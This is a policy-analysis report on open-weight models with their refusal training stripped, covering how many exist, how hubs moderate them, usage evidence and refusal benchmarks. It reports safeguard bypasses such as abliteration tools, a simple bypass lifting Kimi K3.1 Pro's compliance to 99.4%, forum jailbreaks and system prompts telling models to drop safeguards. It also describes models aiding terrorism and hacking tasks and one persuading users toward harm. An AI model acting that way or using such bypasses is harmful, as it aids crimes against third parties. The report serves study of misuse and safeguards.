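Published counts of stripped models range from about 3,500 to more than 15,000, mostly because they measure different things. NPR reported that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 "abliterated" models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 for July, counting models with any of three tags that mark a stripped model. A public catalogue of abliterated models lists more than 15,000 by its own count, from over 3,600 authors.

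| Count | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 2024 | Models labelled "abliterated" (NPR) |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models labelled "abliterated" (NPR) |
| Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models with any of three tags (Stokel-Walker) |
| 3,471 | Early March 2026 | Originals only (10a Labs) |
| 11,635 | Early March 2026 | Originals and repackaged copies (10a Labs) |
| Over 15,000 | 2026 | Originals and repackaged copies (online catalogue) |

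The counts of 6,000 and 6,500 depend on labels that many uploaders don't use. That probably explains why 10a Labs, which used far more search terms, found nearly twice as many models several months earlier. The May and July counts cover different labels, so the small difference between them doesn't show that growth had slowed.

The catalogue's figure is consistent with the one from 10a Labs. Both include repackaged copies, as does the upload rate of roughly 1,000 stripped models a month in early 2026. At that rate, a total of 11,635 in early March would have reached 15,000 by about mid-June. It's unclear from the catalogue whether it still counts models that are no longer on the hub, so fewer may be available at any given time.

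The supply of stripped models has grown tenfold, as NPR reported, but getting one has not become easier to the same degree. For most purposes, a user needs only one model that is recent, capable and simple to run, so another thousand copies add little.

### What Hugging Face bans and removes

Hugging Face does not ban stripped models as such. According to Stokel-Walker, its content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A stripped model can do some of these things, but its maker may not have designed it to. The company also keeps wide discretion over other machine-learning content (ConductAtlas, *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content*), so it could remove more than it does.

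Moderating models is harder than moderating pictures or posts. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the risks of an AI model need more in-depth analysis than those of static content. Moderators can't tell what a model will say by looking at its weights, so in practice they have to go largely by the name and description, which the uploader writes.

In October 2026, Hugging Face took down a stripped version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for "offensive cyber". Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had another stripped version of GLM-5.3 on the site, though users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other people's models also remained available, including one whose makers said they had tested it on writing ransomware. A user searching for the deleted model would therefore have found a close substitute in the same search. Hugging Face did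 not respond when asked why it had removed one model and left the others.

In November 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns. Account holders must now take steps to stop people using their models to make child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, and the company must enforce this. The new terms could apply to stripped language models, since a model that never refuses will write pro-terror material on request. But thousands of stripped models are still on the site, so Hugging Face apparently has not interpreted the terms that way.

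10a Labs argues that removing an original does little to reduce availability, because copies survive in other accounts, in other formats and in Ollama's library. It states this more confidently than its evidence supports. One of the three biggest repackagers, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They say its models persist elsewhere, but they did not measure how many do, and they don't say whether Hugging Face or the account's owner removed them. Some originals may also have no copies, since the figure of 2.4 copies per original is an average.

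Removing repackaged copies might achieve more. With the 936 gone, one team had made about 45% of the remaining copies in the study. If Hugging Face closed that team's accounts, many stripped models would become harder to run at home, at least until someone else repackaged them. The team also converts many ordinary models, so closing its accounts would inconvenience many people who don't use stripped ones.

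Image-generating models provide a rough test of what happens when a hub bans a whole category of model. In May 2025 the hub Civitai announced that it would stop hosting models that imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organised an archive, downloaded the models and reuploaded them to Hugging Face. The models survived the ban because users had advance notice and a bigger hub was available. A ban by Hugging Face itself would be a different test, since no other hub has its reach.

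In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip models themselves but thinks it unhelpful that Hugging Face makes stripped models available to everyone. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that he was working to keep it accessible if hubs started taking stripped models down. Access to the tool would then help people with some skill, but the least skilled would depend more on websites.

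### People who never look

Defenders of refusal training can reply that easy access matters only to people who know about it and go looking. Orr (2026) writes in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* that the vast majority of people use AI through proprietary models and their official apps. Orr co-founded Alice, which has a commercial interest in making stripped models sound alarming, so this concession is somewhat more credible coming from him, though he gives no figures.

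Stripped models also vary in how reliably they comply. Alice used the automated tool to strip six models, which then answered between 96% and 100% of 110 dangerous requests. The 20 models that Sokhansanj tested answered an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests, according to 10a Labs. A person who picks a stripped model at random may therefore run into refusals. Some people will also hesitate to type a criminal plan into the website of a company they have never heard of, or to leave a payment record there.

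No published survey appears to have measured how many people know that stripped models exist, and the indirect evidence is poor. The automated tool had 17,800 stars on GitHub in April 2026, which shows that it was well known among programmers but not whether anyone else had heard of it. Download counts can't be converted into a number of people.

Awareness of stripped models matters among people who use open-weight models, not the public as a whole, because refusal training on a model can only deter its users. Those who run one at home know more than most. They have already installed a program such as Ollama and picked a model from a list, where some of the names may include the word "uncensored". Switching to a stripped model means repeating the same steps. The argument that people don't know about stripped models is stronger for those who use an open-weight model through somebody else's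 app, since they may not know which model it is or that it has other versions.

A refusal can prompt people to look for a stripped model. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where one user asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended the automated tool. Sellers also want to reach people who have just been refused. The code of Abliteration's home page includes the search keywords "openai refused prompt alternative" and "claude refused prompt alternative". Search engines mostly ignore such keywords, but these show whom the company hopes to attract.

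A fairly cheap survey could fill much of this gap. Researchers could ask people who run open-weight models whether they had heard of stripped versions, whether they had tried one, and what they did the last time a model refused a request. Most respondents would have no harmful aim, so their answers would not describe misusers directly, but they would at least show whether many people who run open-weight models are unaware of stripped versions.

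## Which open-weight models do people actually run?

People download many models that they hardly use, and they use others without downloading them. A scan of computers running open-weight models and evidence from hosting companies suggest that most people run mainstream models, and that on large hosting services these are nearly always stock versions. The clearest figures come from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosted models. A stripped model that it has offered since July 2025 handles at most about one in 10,000 of the tokens (word fragments) that pass through the service. The evidence on home computers is much weaker.

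### A scan of exposed computers

Ollama, the free program for running models at home, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to the internet, and anyone who finds it can then see which models it has installed. Security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, to look for these exposed computers, or hosts. Their study, *Silent Brothers*, found 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days.

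Meta's Llama was the most common model family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2. The order was the same whether measured by hosts, individual observations or days online.

This ranking doesn't show whether people run stock models, because it would almost certainly count a Llama stripped of its refusal training as a Llama. The researchers got their data by querying Ollama, which gives each model a family label. The label describes the model's internal design, not its maker or whether it refuses requests. For example, Ollama's page for *dolphin-mistral:7b-v2.6-dpo-laser-q4_K_M* describes an uncensored model based on one from Mistral, but labels it "llama". If the ranking uses these labels, the count that puts Llama first also includes some of Mistral's models, both stock and stripped.

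The same method should allow a better count of stripped models, because exposed hosts can list their installed models by name, and the names of stripped models often include "uncensored", "abliterated" or "dolphin". SentinelLABS doesn't report how many hosts had a model with such a name.

SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, or about one in 870, with a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) telling the model to drop its safeguards. It calls this a lower bound because it could read only the prompts that hosts disclosed in their replies.

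A host with these instructions isn't necessarily running a stripped model. Someone can give them to a stock model, which may still refuse. A stripped model doesn't need them. For example, the uncensored Mistral derivative in Ollama's library has a default prompt that only introduces it as Dolphin, a helpful AI assistant, so a host running it with that prompt would not be among the 201. The published results don't rule out that stripped models are as common on these hosts as they are among Hugging Face downloads, at about 5%, in which case nearly 8,800 hosts would have one.

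Exposed hosts are not a representative sample of private users either. A scan misses anyone who installs Ollama on a laptop and keeps the default settings. About a third of the hosts were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, and only another third were on telecom and home networks. In the scan, 36% of hosts appeared just once, while 13% accounted for about three-quarters of all observations, so any count of observations is weighted towards servers that somebody keeps running. Strangers may also be using some of the hosts, since many have no password.

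Even a perfect list of the models installed on each host would not show what each model is used for. The most common setup, found on 41% of hosts, was two or three models. An owner could use a stock model for everyday work and keep another with its refusal training removed for whatever the stock model refuses.

### Ollama's own library

Ollama publishes a download count for each model in its library, and these counts include downloads by private users whom a scan misses. In September 2025, it listed 1.3 million downloads for Llama 2 Uncensored, as many as for Mixtral, a mainstream model from Mistral. In December 2025, it listed five models from the Dolphin series, with 6.2 million downloads in total. The three that Ollama described as uncensored accounted for 2.1 million of those.

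Together, these models had between 3.4 million and 7.5 million downloads, depending on whether all the Dolphin models count as stripped. That adds noticeably to the 43.1 million that Sokhansanj found on Hugging Face, but it doesn't necessarily raise stripped models' share of downloads, because people also download stock models from Ollama. Calculating that share would require adding up the counts for Ollama's whole library.

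Automated requests probably inflate these counts, as they do on Hugging Face. Downloads of the Dolphin model based on Mistral rose from 461,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million by mid-2026, when the model was already two years old.

Ollama also lets people upload models under their own names, outside the main library. Ollama's *huihui ai* page lists one prolific uploader's stripped versions of much newer models, several of which had only 7,000 to 11,000 downloads by mid-2026. The library models have had longer to collect downloads, but they have more than a hundred times as many. This gap fits 10a Labs' finding that developers mostly used whichever stripped model was easiest to install.

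### What people use on hosting services

A hosting company can measure how much people use each model, which a model hub can't. Open-weight models now handle most of the traffic on at least two services for developers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, found that open-weight models had reached about a third of OpenRouter's tokens by late 2025. Their share was 78% in the week of 23 November 2026 (OpenRouter, *State of AI 2026*, 2026). *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reported a 56% share in August on a similar service from Vercel.

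These shares are a poor measure of how many people use open-weight models, because most of the tokens now come from agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task. OpenRouter sorts its customers' access keys by behavior, and keys that behaved like agents accounted for 79% of tokens in November but only 21% of requests. In October, the average agent request was about 24 times as long as the average request from a key that behaved like a person.

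In late November, API keys with human-like usage sent only about a tenth of the tokens, while closed models handled 22%. In principle, all the people behind those keys could have been using closed models. That is very unlikely, but the possibility means that the headline figure is weak evidence of which models individuals use. Closed models also still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter.

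OpenRouter is more informative about the choice between stock and stripped models because it lists a stripped model separately from its parent. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model there in October 2025. It was very probably Venice Uncensored, a stripped 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that OpenRouter had offered since July.

The stripped model was still on OpenRouter a year later. OpenRouter's *Venice* page listed 1.38 billion tokens for it in autumn 2026, without stating the period. OpenRouter was handling at least 18 trillion tokens a day by October, so even if the 1.38 billion were a single day's use, the model's share would be about one in 13,000. Agents inflate the total, so a fairer comparison is with tokens from API keys whose usage looks human. The share would then be roughly one in 1,200, or at least seven times smaller if the 1.38 billion covers a week or more.

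OpenRouter leaves out requests that a user or app keeps private, according to its *AI Model Rankings*. The count could therefore be too low if people who use a stripped model are unusually keen on privacy. But for the stripped model to have 5% of the human traffic, its users would have to hide about 98% of what they sent while everyone else hid nothing.

This is better evidence than download counts that ordinary users stay with stock models. An OpenRouter customer can switch to the stripped model by changing one name in a request, and a free version was available in spring 2026, so neither skill nor money was a barrier. But the stripped model's limited capability was a reason not to switch. It derives from a model that Mistral released in January 2025, and customers can choose far stronger stock models, including two whose free versions were in the top ten in September 2026. Some people who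 wanted a stripped model will also have gone straight to Venice's own site or to a specialist such as Abliteration.

Role-play users have a stronger everyday reason than most people to avoid refusals. Aubakirova and colleagues put role-play, a category that includes adult material, at about 52% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter in mid-2025. Nearly all of that traffic must have gone to models other than the one stripped model. The open-weight developers with the most traffic over the year were DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. Either their stock models write much of the fiction these users want, or the users have learned to phrase requests so that the models accept them. Either possibility would weaken the casual-misuse argument, which depends on stock models refusing and people giving up when they do.

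The role-play figure comes from a sample of about 0.25% of prompts. OpenRouter classified each prompt from at most its first 1,000 characters, and included only customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. Stock models from DeepSeek and Tencent head OpenRouter's more recent list, *Best Roleplay (RP) & Creative Writing AI Models by Usage*, but OpenRouter ranks the models by their total traffic, most of which may have nothing to do with role-play.

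### Large models and their hosts

A model's size largely decides where people run it. The Dolphin model based on Mistral has 7.2 billion parameters and takes up 4.4 gigabytes compressed, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. With the same compression it would take up about 1.7 terabytes, roughly a hundred times the memory of a 16-gigabyte machine that can run gpt-oss-20b.

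Home users therefore mostly run small models. In the scan, models with between 8 and 14 billion parameters were the most common, found on 26% of hosts, and the two smaller size bands were close behind. Lambert and Brand found that models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three-quarters of the downloads they tracked.

By contrast, Aubakirova and colleagues found that models with fewer than 15 billion parameters lost share on the hosting service OpenRouter during 2025 as customers moved to larger ones. They caution that total use of small models may still have grown, because small models are the ones people most often run themselves, and OpenRouter's data doesn't include that use.

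The two groups favour different model families. Llama was first in the scan, but its share on OpenRouter fell to zero by August 2025 in Lambert and Brand's data, which cover only the ten most-used open models each month. Most of the leading models on OpenRouter are now Chinese. In the week to 22 November 2026, one version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash handled 65 trillion of the 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Neither source shows what the other group runs, and a finding about small models on home computers may not hold for large models on a server.

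Most casual users can reach a model the size of Kimi K3 only through a host, which decides whether to offer the original or a version with the refusal training removed. One such modified model on Ollama, with just over a trillion parameters, had 11,000 downloads by mid-2026. Compressed like the Dolphin model, it would fill more than 600 gigabytes, so few of those downloads can have led to someone running it at home. Size keeps unskilled people from using large modified models only as long as hosts decline to serve them, and the host Abliteration already serves one.

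The argument that refusal training deters casual misuse therefore looks strongest for the largest models, since a casual misuser who uses one will probably get the unmodified version. But when a request to a hosted model is refused, the reason may be the host's own filters or monitoring rather than the refusal training.

Suppose that people send a hosted model 100 harmful requests. The host's filter would block 70 of them, the model would refuse 60, and 50 are on both lists. Together the two defences stop 80. Without refusal training the filter would still stop 70, so the training prevents 10 requests from succeeding and not 60. On a home computer with no filter, the same training would stop all 60, provided that the person ran the stock model. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

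Refusal training adds the most protection on small models run at home, but versions with the refusals removed are also easiest to get there. Such versions are harder to get for large hosted models, where refusals may duplicate the host's own safeguards. Refusals matter more on hosts that filter nothing.

### People missing from the figures

None of these sources covers the apps and websites that model developers run themselves. Yicai Global notes that OpenRouter's figures exclude consumer apps, model developers' own programming interfaces, cloud platforms and models that organisations run on their own machines. OpenRouter's customers are largely software developers. A teenager who wants bullying messages is more likely to open DeepSeek's free app than to obtain an access key, and the app runs a stock model with any filters that DeepSeek has added.

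Few ordinary users choose a model with its refusal training removed when the same service also offers one that still has it. The scan of home computers does not contradict this, but it is too crude to confirm it.

Like download counts, these figures can't show which models misusers choose, because there may be so few misusers. In spring 2026, the free version of Venice Uncensored handled about 22.4 million tokens a day, according to OpenRouter. At the average length of a request from a person, that is about 6,400 requests, or perhaps a thousand conversations. This is a negligible share of OpenRouter's traffic, but it would be a lot of crime if the conversations were criminal, and they could equally be almost all fiction writing.

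A hosting company that offers both original and stripped models could check which ones were used by accounts it closed for abuse, and whether those accounts had moved to a stripped model after a refusal. This would miss people who were never caught, and it would work only if the company keeps records. But it would show which models people with a harmful aim use, which counts of hosts, downloads or tokens cannot show.

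## Does a stock model turn a casual misuser away?

Stock models refuse most plainly harmful requests, and some of the newest refuse nearly all. They refuse much less reliably when a harmful request resembles ordinary work, and their refusals vary widely by developer and subject. A recent model will probably refuse a blunt request for bomb-making instructions, but it may well answer a question about how to avoid detection.

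### Stock and stripped models on the same requests

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj sent 50 harmful requests to 20 stripped models and five stock ones, all of which can run on a high-end home computer. On average, the stripped models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the stock models with 19.2%. (The 74.1% that 10a Labs quotes for the stripped models appears to come from an earlier version of the study.)

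The requests are reasonably close to what a casual misuser might type. All but three ask directly for something harmful, without trying to trick the model. They cover subjects such as criminal instructions, election disinformation, stereotyping and content that breaks EU or Chinese rules on AI. DeepSeek's R1 model drafted the requests and Sokhansanj edited them by hand, avoiding the standard test sets because people who strip refusals from models may have used those in training.

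OpenAI's GPT-5 sorted each response into one of six categories. Sokhansanj counted full and partial help as compliance and everything else as refusal, including nonsense and errors, which made up about 3% of the stripped models' responses. To check the grading, Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses by hand. GPT-5 agreed with these labels on whether the model had complied 99.7% of the time, but Meta's Llama 3.3 agreed only 68.3% of the time. The choice of grader can therefore change a result considerably, and small differences between studies with different graders mean little. Sokhansanj also designed the categories, which limits how much the hand-labelling can confirm.

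DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B raised the average for the five stock models. It complied with 39% of the requests, while the other four averaged about 14%. DeepSeek made it by training one of Alibaba's Qwen models on text from R1. Alibaba's own Qwen models were among the strictest in the study, so the weakness seems to come from DeepSeek's version. A person choosing from a list of models could not tell from its name that it refuses less than the others.

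Compliance also depended on the subject of the request. The stock models complied with almost none of the requests for harmful instructions, a category that includes help with phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). The stripped models complied with more than 75% of them. The stock models complied with 30% of requests for misinformation of the kind that EU rules cover, and often complied with requests that conflict with Chinese rules on social stability and deepfakes. Their average compliance rate of 19.2% therefore understates how well they refuse to help with ordinary crime. But the 50 requests were spread over many categories, so the near-zero figure for harmful instructions rests on only a few requests per model.

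### Requests for help with terrorism

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from exploiting the internet, tested more models on a narrower subject. In July 2026 it published pilot results from its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, for which it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models. Four were closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. The other 23 were open-weight and included two stripped models for comparison. Each test was a single question, with no second attempt after a refusal.

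The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous but supplied the content anyway. Judging responses only by their openings could count those as refusals and give a rate of 72%. About a third of all responses gave real help with making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack, beyond what an ordinary web search would return.

The overall refusal rate of 57% includes the two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. If every model received the same number of prompts, the 25 stock models refused about 61% outright. Four of those 25 are closed models. Even if those four refused everything, the 21 stock open-weight models must have refused at least about 54%.

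The true figure for stock open-weight models is probably closer to 61%, because closed models were not consistently stricter. The two models ranked safest were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. MiniMax, another open-weight developer, ranked close behind. Releasing the weights evidently doesn't prevent a developer from training a model to refuse well. The exact ranking is somewhat uncertain, though, because it rests on fewer than a hundred responses per model.

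Models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security (how to avoid detection), planning with AI agents, and autonomous operations. Tech Against Terrorism suspects that developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask. Another likely reason is that advice on avoiding detection also helps journalists, dissidents and people hiding from an abusive partner, so a model that refused all such requests would turn away many innocent users. Compliance also rose from 17% when users stated an openly harmful purpose to 42% when they said the request was for research.

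Terrorism fits the casual-misuse argument poorly, because most people who plan attacks spend long enough planning to try another model. The pilot also covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of terrorist misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has listed. But refusals are probably uneven for lesser crimes too. A model can refuse to explain how to make a weapon and still help someone find out where a former partner lives, because the second request looks like many innocent ones.

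### Differences between developers

Some recent open-weight models almost always refuse blunt requests. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked Moonshot's newest model directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. A simple bypass raised that to as much as 99.4%. The refusals therefore work against people who ask once and give up, but offer little protection against anyone who learns of the bypass.

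K2-Horizon is another recent open model. Its developers' paper, *K2-Horizon* (2026), compares it with Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash, using the same prompts and grader for all three. On harmful requests specific to the United Arab Emirates, K2-Horizon refused 99.5% and the other two refused 96% each. The developers suggest that the other models missed some requests because they didn't recognise them as harmful without the regional context. The developers have an interest in a comparison that favours their own model, but even the rivals refused nearly all of the requests.

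These results may overstate how often the models refuse, because test prompts are often blunter than real requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found that the stock versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3 refused over 95% of 647 blunt requests but answered many of the same requests when they were worded more softly. Some casual misusers will use softer wording without trying to avoid a refusal, because people seldom describe their own plans as crimes.

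Other tests show large gaps between developers. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four large stock models on Chinese safety questions and graded their answers. It also recorded how often each model gave an unsafe answer that was highly actionable, meaning that a person could readily use it. The table gives the results for three of the models. The fourth, DeepSeek V3.2, gave more unsafe answers than Qwen3.5 or MiniMax M2.5 but fewer than Kimi K2.5.

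| Stock model | Unsafe answers | Unsafe and highly actionable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 11.1% | 4.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 12.9% | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 28.4% | 18.6% |

A misuser who sent questions like these to Qwen3.5 instead of Kimi K2.5 would get about 60% fewer unsafe answers and 77% fewer highly actionable ones. The casual-misuse argument may therefore hold for only some developers' releases. A lax stock model can also weaken the effect of a strict one, because a person whom Qwen3.5 refuses to help can try Kimi K2.5, which takes no more skill and doesn't require knowing that stripped models exist.

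A model can avoid doing harm without refusing. Kimi K2.5 refused about 32% of the questions, yet about 72% of its answers were safe, so many of the safe answers were not refusals. A model might respond to a harmful question with a warning or general information that is no use to a misuser. Tests that count only refusals as safe can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

### Kimi K3 with and without a filter

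A hosting company's filter can strongly affect the results of a refusal test. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested Kimi K3 both through Moonshot's own service, which has a filter, and on another company's servers without one. On the unfiltered servers, K3 refused 86.5% of unsafe prompts and only 4% of harmless ones. Through Moonshot's service, the refusal rates were 98% for unsafe prompts and 70% for harmless ones. Agarwal attributes the higher rates mainly to the filter, because many harmless questions got blank replies. A filter that blocks most harmless prompts in a test probably blocks most harmful ones too, so refusal training may add little on Moonshot's service.

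K3's refusals also depended on the task. Agarwal tested whether it would try to persuade a user to accept something plainly harmful. It never tried on Moonshot's service, but did in 58% of cases on the unfiltered servers. The filter may not explain the whole difference, because on the unfiltered servers Agarwal had also turned off K3's reasoning, the working-out a model does before it answers.

The audit is one person's work, and an appendix gives quite different figures for what seems to be the same refusal test, so the 86.5% is a rough estimate. But it fits with the other evidence that K3 refuses most blunt requests.

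### Hacking tasks

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on hacking and did not report any refusals. They published their joint results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a few days before Moonshot released the weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, or to attack a simulated company network. The assessment covered only hacking, so it doesn't show whether K3 would refuse to help with fraud, weapons or harassment.

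K3 often failed at tasks it was willing to attempt. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On a network with no active defenders, K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In 41 tests of writing exploits for the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, whereas the leading American models did so in about half. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their capabilities, so the comparison doesn't show that American companies' public services would have refused the same tasks.

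In October, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking capabilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. But in December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model refused none of the hacking tasks and matched a leading closed model of June 2026 on three simulated networks.

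The same model refused nearly every direct request in the tests by Struppek and colleagues, which included requests for help with cyber attacks. The results probably differ because the two tests present the work differently. A direct request for help with an attack is easy to recognise as harmful, whereas a series of technical steps on a network can look like the work of a security tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems.

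Casual misusers are more likely to type a direct request into a chat window than to set up a model to attack a network autonomously, which currently takes some skill and effort. K3.1 Pro's refusals would usually stop them in chat. If applications make autonomous attacks easy for anyone to set up, refusal training that works mainly in conversation will stop fewer casual misusers than chat tests suggest.

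### Novices with dangerous questions

Researchers wrote the prompts in all these tests, but *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied how people with little biology experience used AI over several hours. The participants worked on dual-use questions, whose answers could help with either legitimate research or weapons. Those who could use AI models had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for those who had only the internet. Of those with AI, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

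The models named in the study are all closed: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. Participants could also use a range of other models. The study therefore does not directly test stock open-weight models. It would be somewhat surprising if those had been more of an obstacle, since their developers can't add the central filters and monitoring that a closed model's developer can. But Falcon3's strong result in the terrorism benchmark shows that some open-weight models refuse as reliably as the best closed ones.

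The 89.6% is also a weaker finding than it first appears. Zhang and colleagues used AI models and other software to search participants' notes for signs of difficulty. They had asked participants to describe times when the AI was unhelpful or frustrating, but the suggested questions did not mention refusals, so someone who met a refusal and quickly moved on might not have written about it. The study also had only 57 participants, but its percentages fit a base of 77, so they may count some people more than once.

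Most of the tasks gave a model little reason to refuse. Many were multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods, of the kind a biology student might ask. Some models did refuse parts of the most sensitive task, a long exercise in virology. The study suggests that models will rarely refuse questions that look like coursework. It doesn't show that a model would help someone who openly asked how to make a weapon.

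The participants were also not casual users. They spent up to 13 hours on a task, and some had experience testing AI models or writing prompts. They could also switch to another model when one was unhelpful. A person who tries a single model for ten minutes would probably find refusals a bigger obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations. Their study does not show this, because it had no third group using the same models without safeguards. They also suggest that misleading answers might deter misuse better than refusals, because people recognise a refusal and look for help elsewhere. This might work against determined misusers, but a model trained to mislead would also give false answers to students and researchers who ask the same questions.

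### From requests to harm

Refusal tests measure how many requests a model refuses, but the casual-misuse argument is about how many people it turns away, and a person may send more than one request. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and each request has the same independent chance of success, someone who sends five has a 41% chance of getting at least one answer. The real chance is lower for someone who keeps asking for the same thing, because a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse a similar one. It is closer to 41% for someone who asks five quite different questions.

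A person who gets an answer may still be unable to use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which novices did biology tasks in a real laboratory. AI assistance did not raise the share who completed them, although it seemed to help people get started and progress further. Participants with AI also became less confident over the weeks that it was useful.

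For harms that need laboratory skill, an answer that refusal training fails to block may therefore do less damage than a compliance rate suggests. Bullying messages and phishing emails need no such skill, because the person only has to send what the model writes. These are the harms that refusals affect most directly and that casual misusers are most able to commit. But a person who asks for a polite reminder about an unpaid bill may get a letter usable for fraud without ever seeing a refusal.

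## Which AI tools do cybercriminals use?

Cybercriminals who discuss AI on underground forums mostly talk about the same commercial chatbots everyone else uses. The safeguards on those chatbots seem to hold back less skilled people, which is some of the best evidence that small obstacles reduce misuse. It is weaker evidence for refusal training on open-weight models, because the owner of a closed model can also fix its weaknesses and ban users. Some forum members guide newcomers to models with the refusal training removed, but nobody has counted how many people follow the advice.

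### What forum members use AI for

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "prompt" and "AI". They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. About 600 of those came from random samples. They used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to pick out the rest as likely to concern coding or hacking with AI.

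The figure of 97,895 greatly overstates how much criminals talk about AI. Search terms such as "model" and "prompt" have many other meanings, and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread. When the researchers grouped the threads by subject, they found 11 topics about AI, which never had more than 100 threads in a month. That is an undercount, because the software left some threads unsorted, including 44% of those on one site's AI boards.

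AI made the most difference in schemes that people already ran on a large scale for small returns. Forum members used chatbots to fill websites built to earn advertising money, write e-books, run social media bots and keep up conversations in romance scams. Even these schemes took a lot of human work, such as editing text so that search engines would not rank it lower.

Refusal training can do little about most of this, because a request for a blog post or a friendly message looks harmless whatever the person plans to do with the answer.

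Chatbots were less useful for hacking. People who could already program used them to save time, as they had used search engines and reference sheets before, and often for legitimate work. Novices got little out of them and did better with other people's scripts, which are sold or given away on the forums. In the data up to December 2025, Hughes and colleagues saw no credible account of anyone using a chatbot to find a new software flaw.

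Hughes and colleagues found that AI had made inroads into some kinds of fraud. They also found that forum members had widely adopted it for coding by 2026, although only those with existing skills used it effectively. The headline of the University of Edinburgh's press summary, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, overstates the study's results.

Fraudsters on Dread, one of the largest English-language forums on the dark web, also seem to use AI selectively. For *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues collected 67,976 posts made up to January 2026 in nine Dread communities, and matched each community to a stage of fraud. Members discussed AI heavily in communities that share tools, stolen data and techniques, but hardly mentioned it in those about forging documents, defrauding banks and laundering money.

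Those last communities account for only a tenth of the posts, and people who are moving stolen money may prefer not to describe their methods. Still, the pattern suggests that fraudsters use AI mainly while they are learning or preparing. If so, they would encounter refusals early, when they have invested little and might be easier to deter.

### Why small obstacles can matter

Hughes and colleagues explain their findings by comparing cybercriminals to small technology start-ups. Most have no research budget or outside investors, so they usually copy what already works instead of inventing something new. A new tool has to compete with ready-made scripts that cost little or nothing. The security company ReliaQuest likewise finds that the underground market centres on access to existing models, because good offensive tools are expensive and difficult to build.

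On this view, a safeguard that can be broken can still reduce crime if it makes a scheme cost more than it earns. Some of these schemes earn just a few hundred dollars a week.

Forum members had some early success with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model answer what it would normally refuse. After late 2024, they complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough "friction and cost" to prevent sustained, large-scale criminal use of AI, even where the safeguards are fairly easy to get around.

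That conclusion is about the scale of crime, while the casual-misuse argument is about whether a person gives up at all. A safeguard could keep a fraudster from producing 10,000 messages a day without stopping someone who wants only ten.

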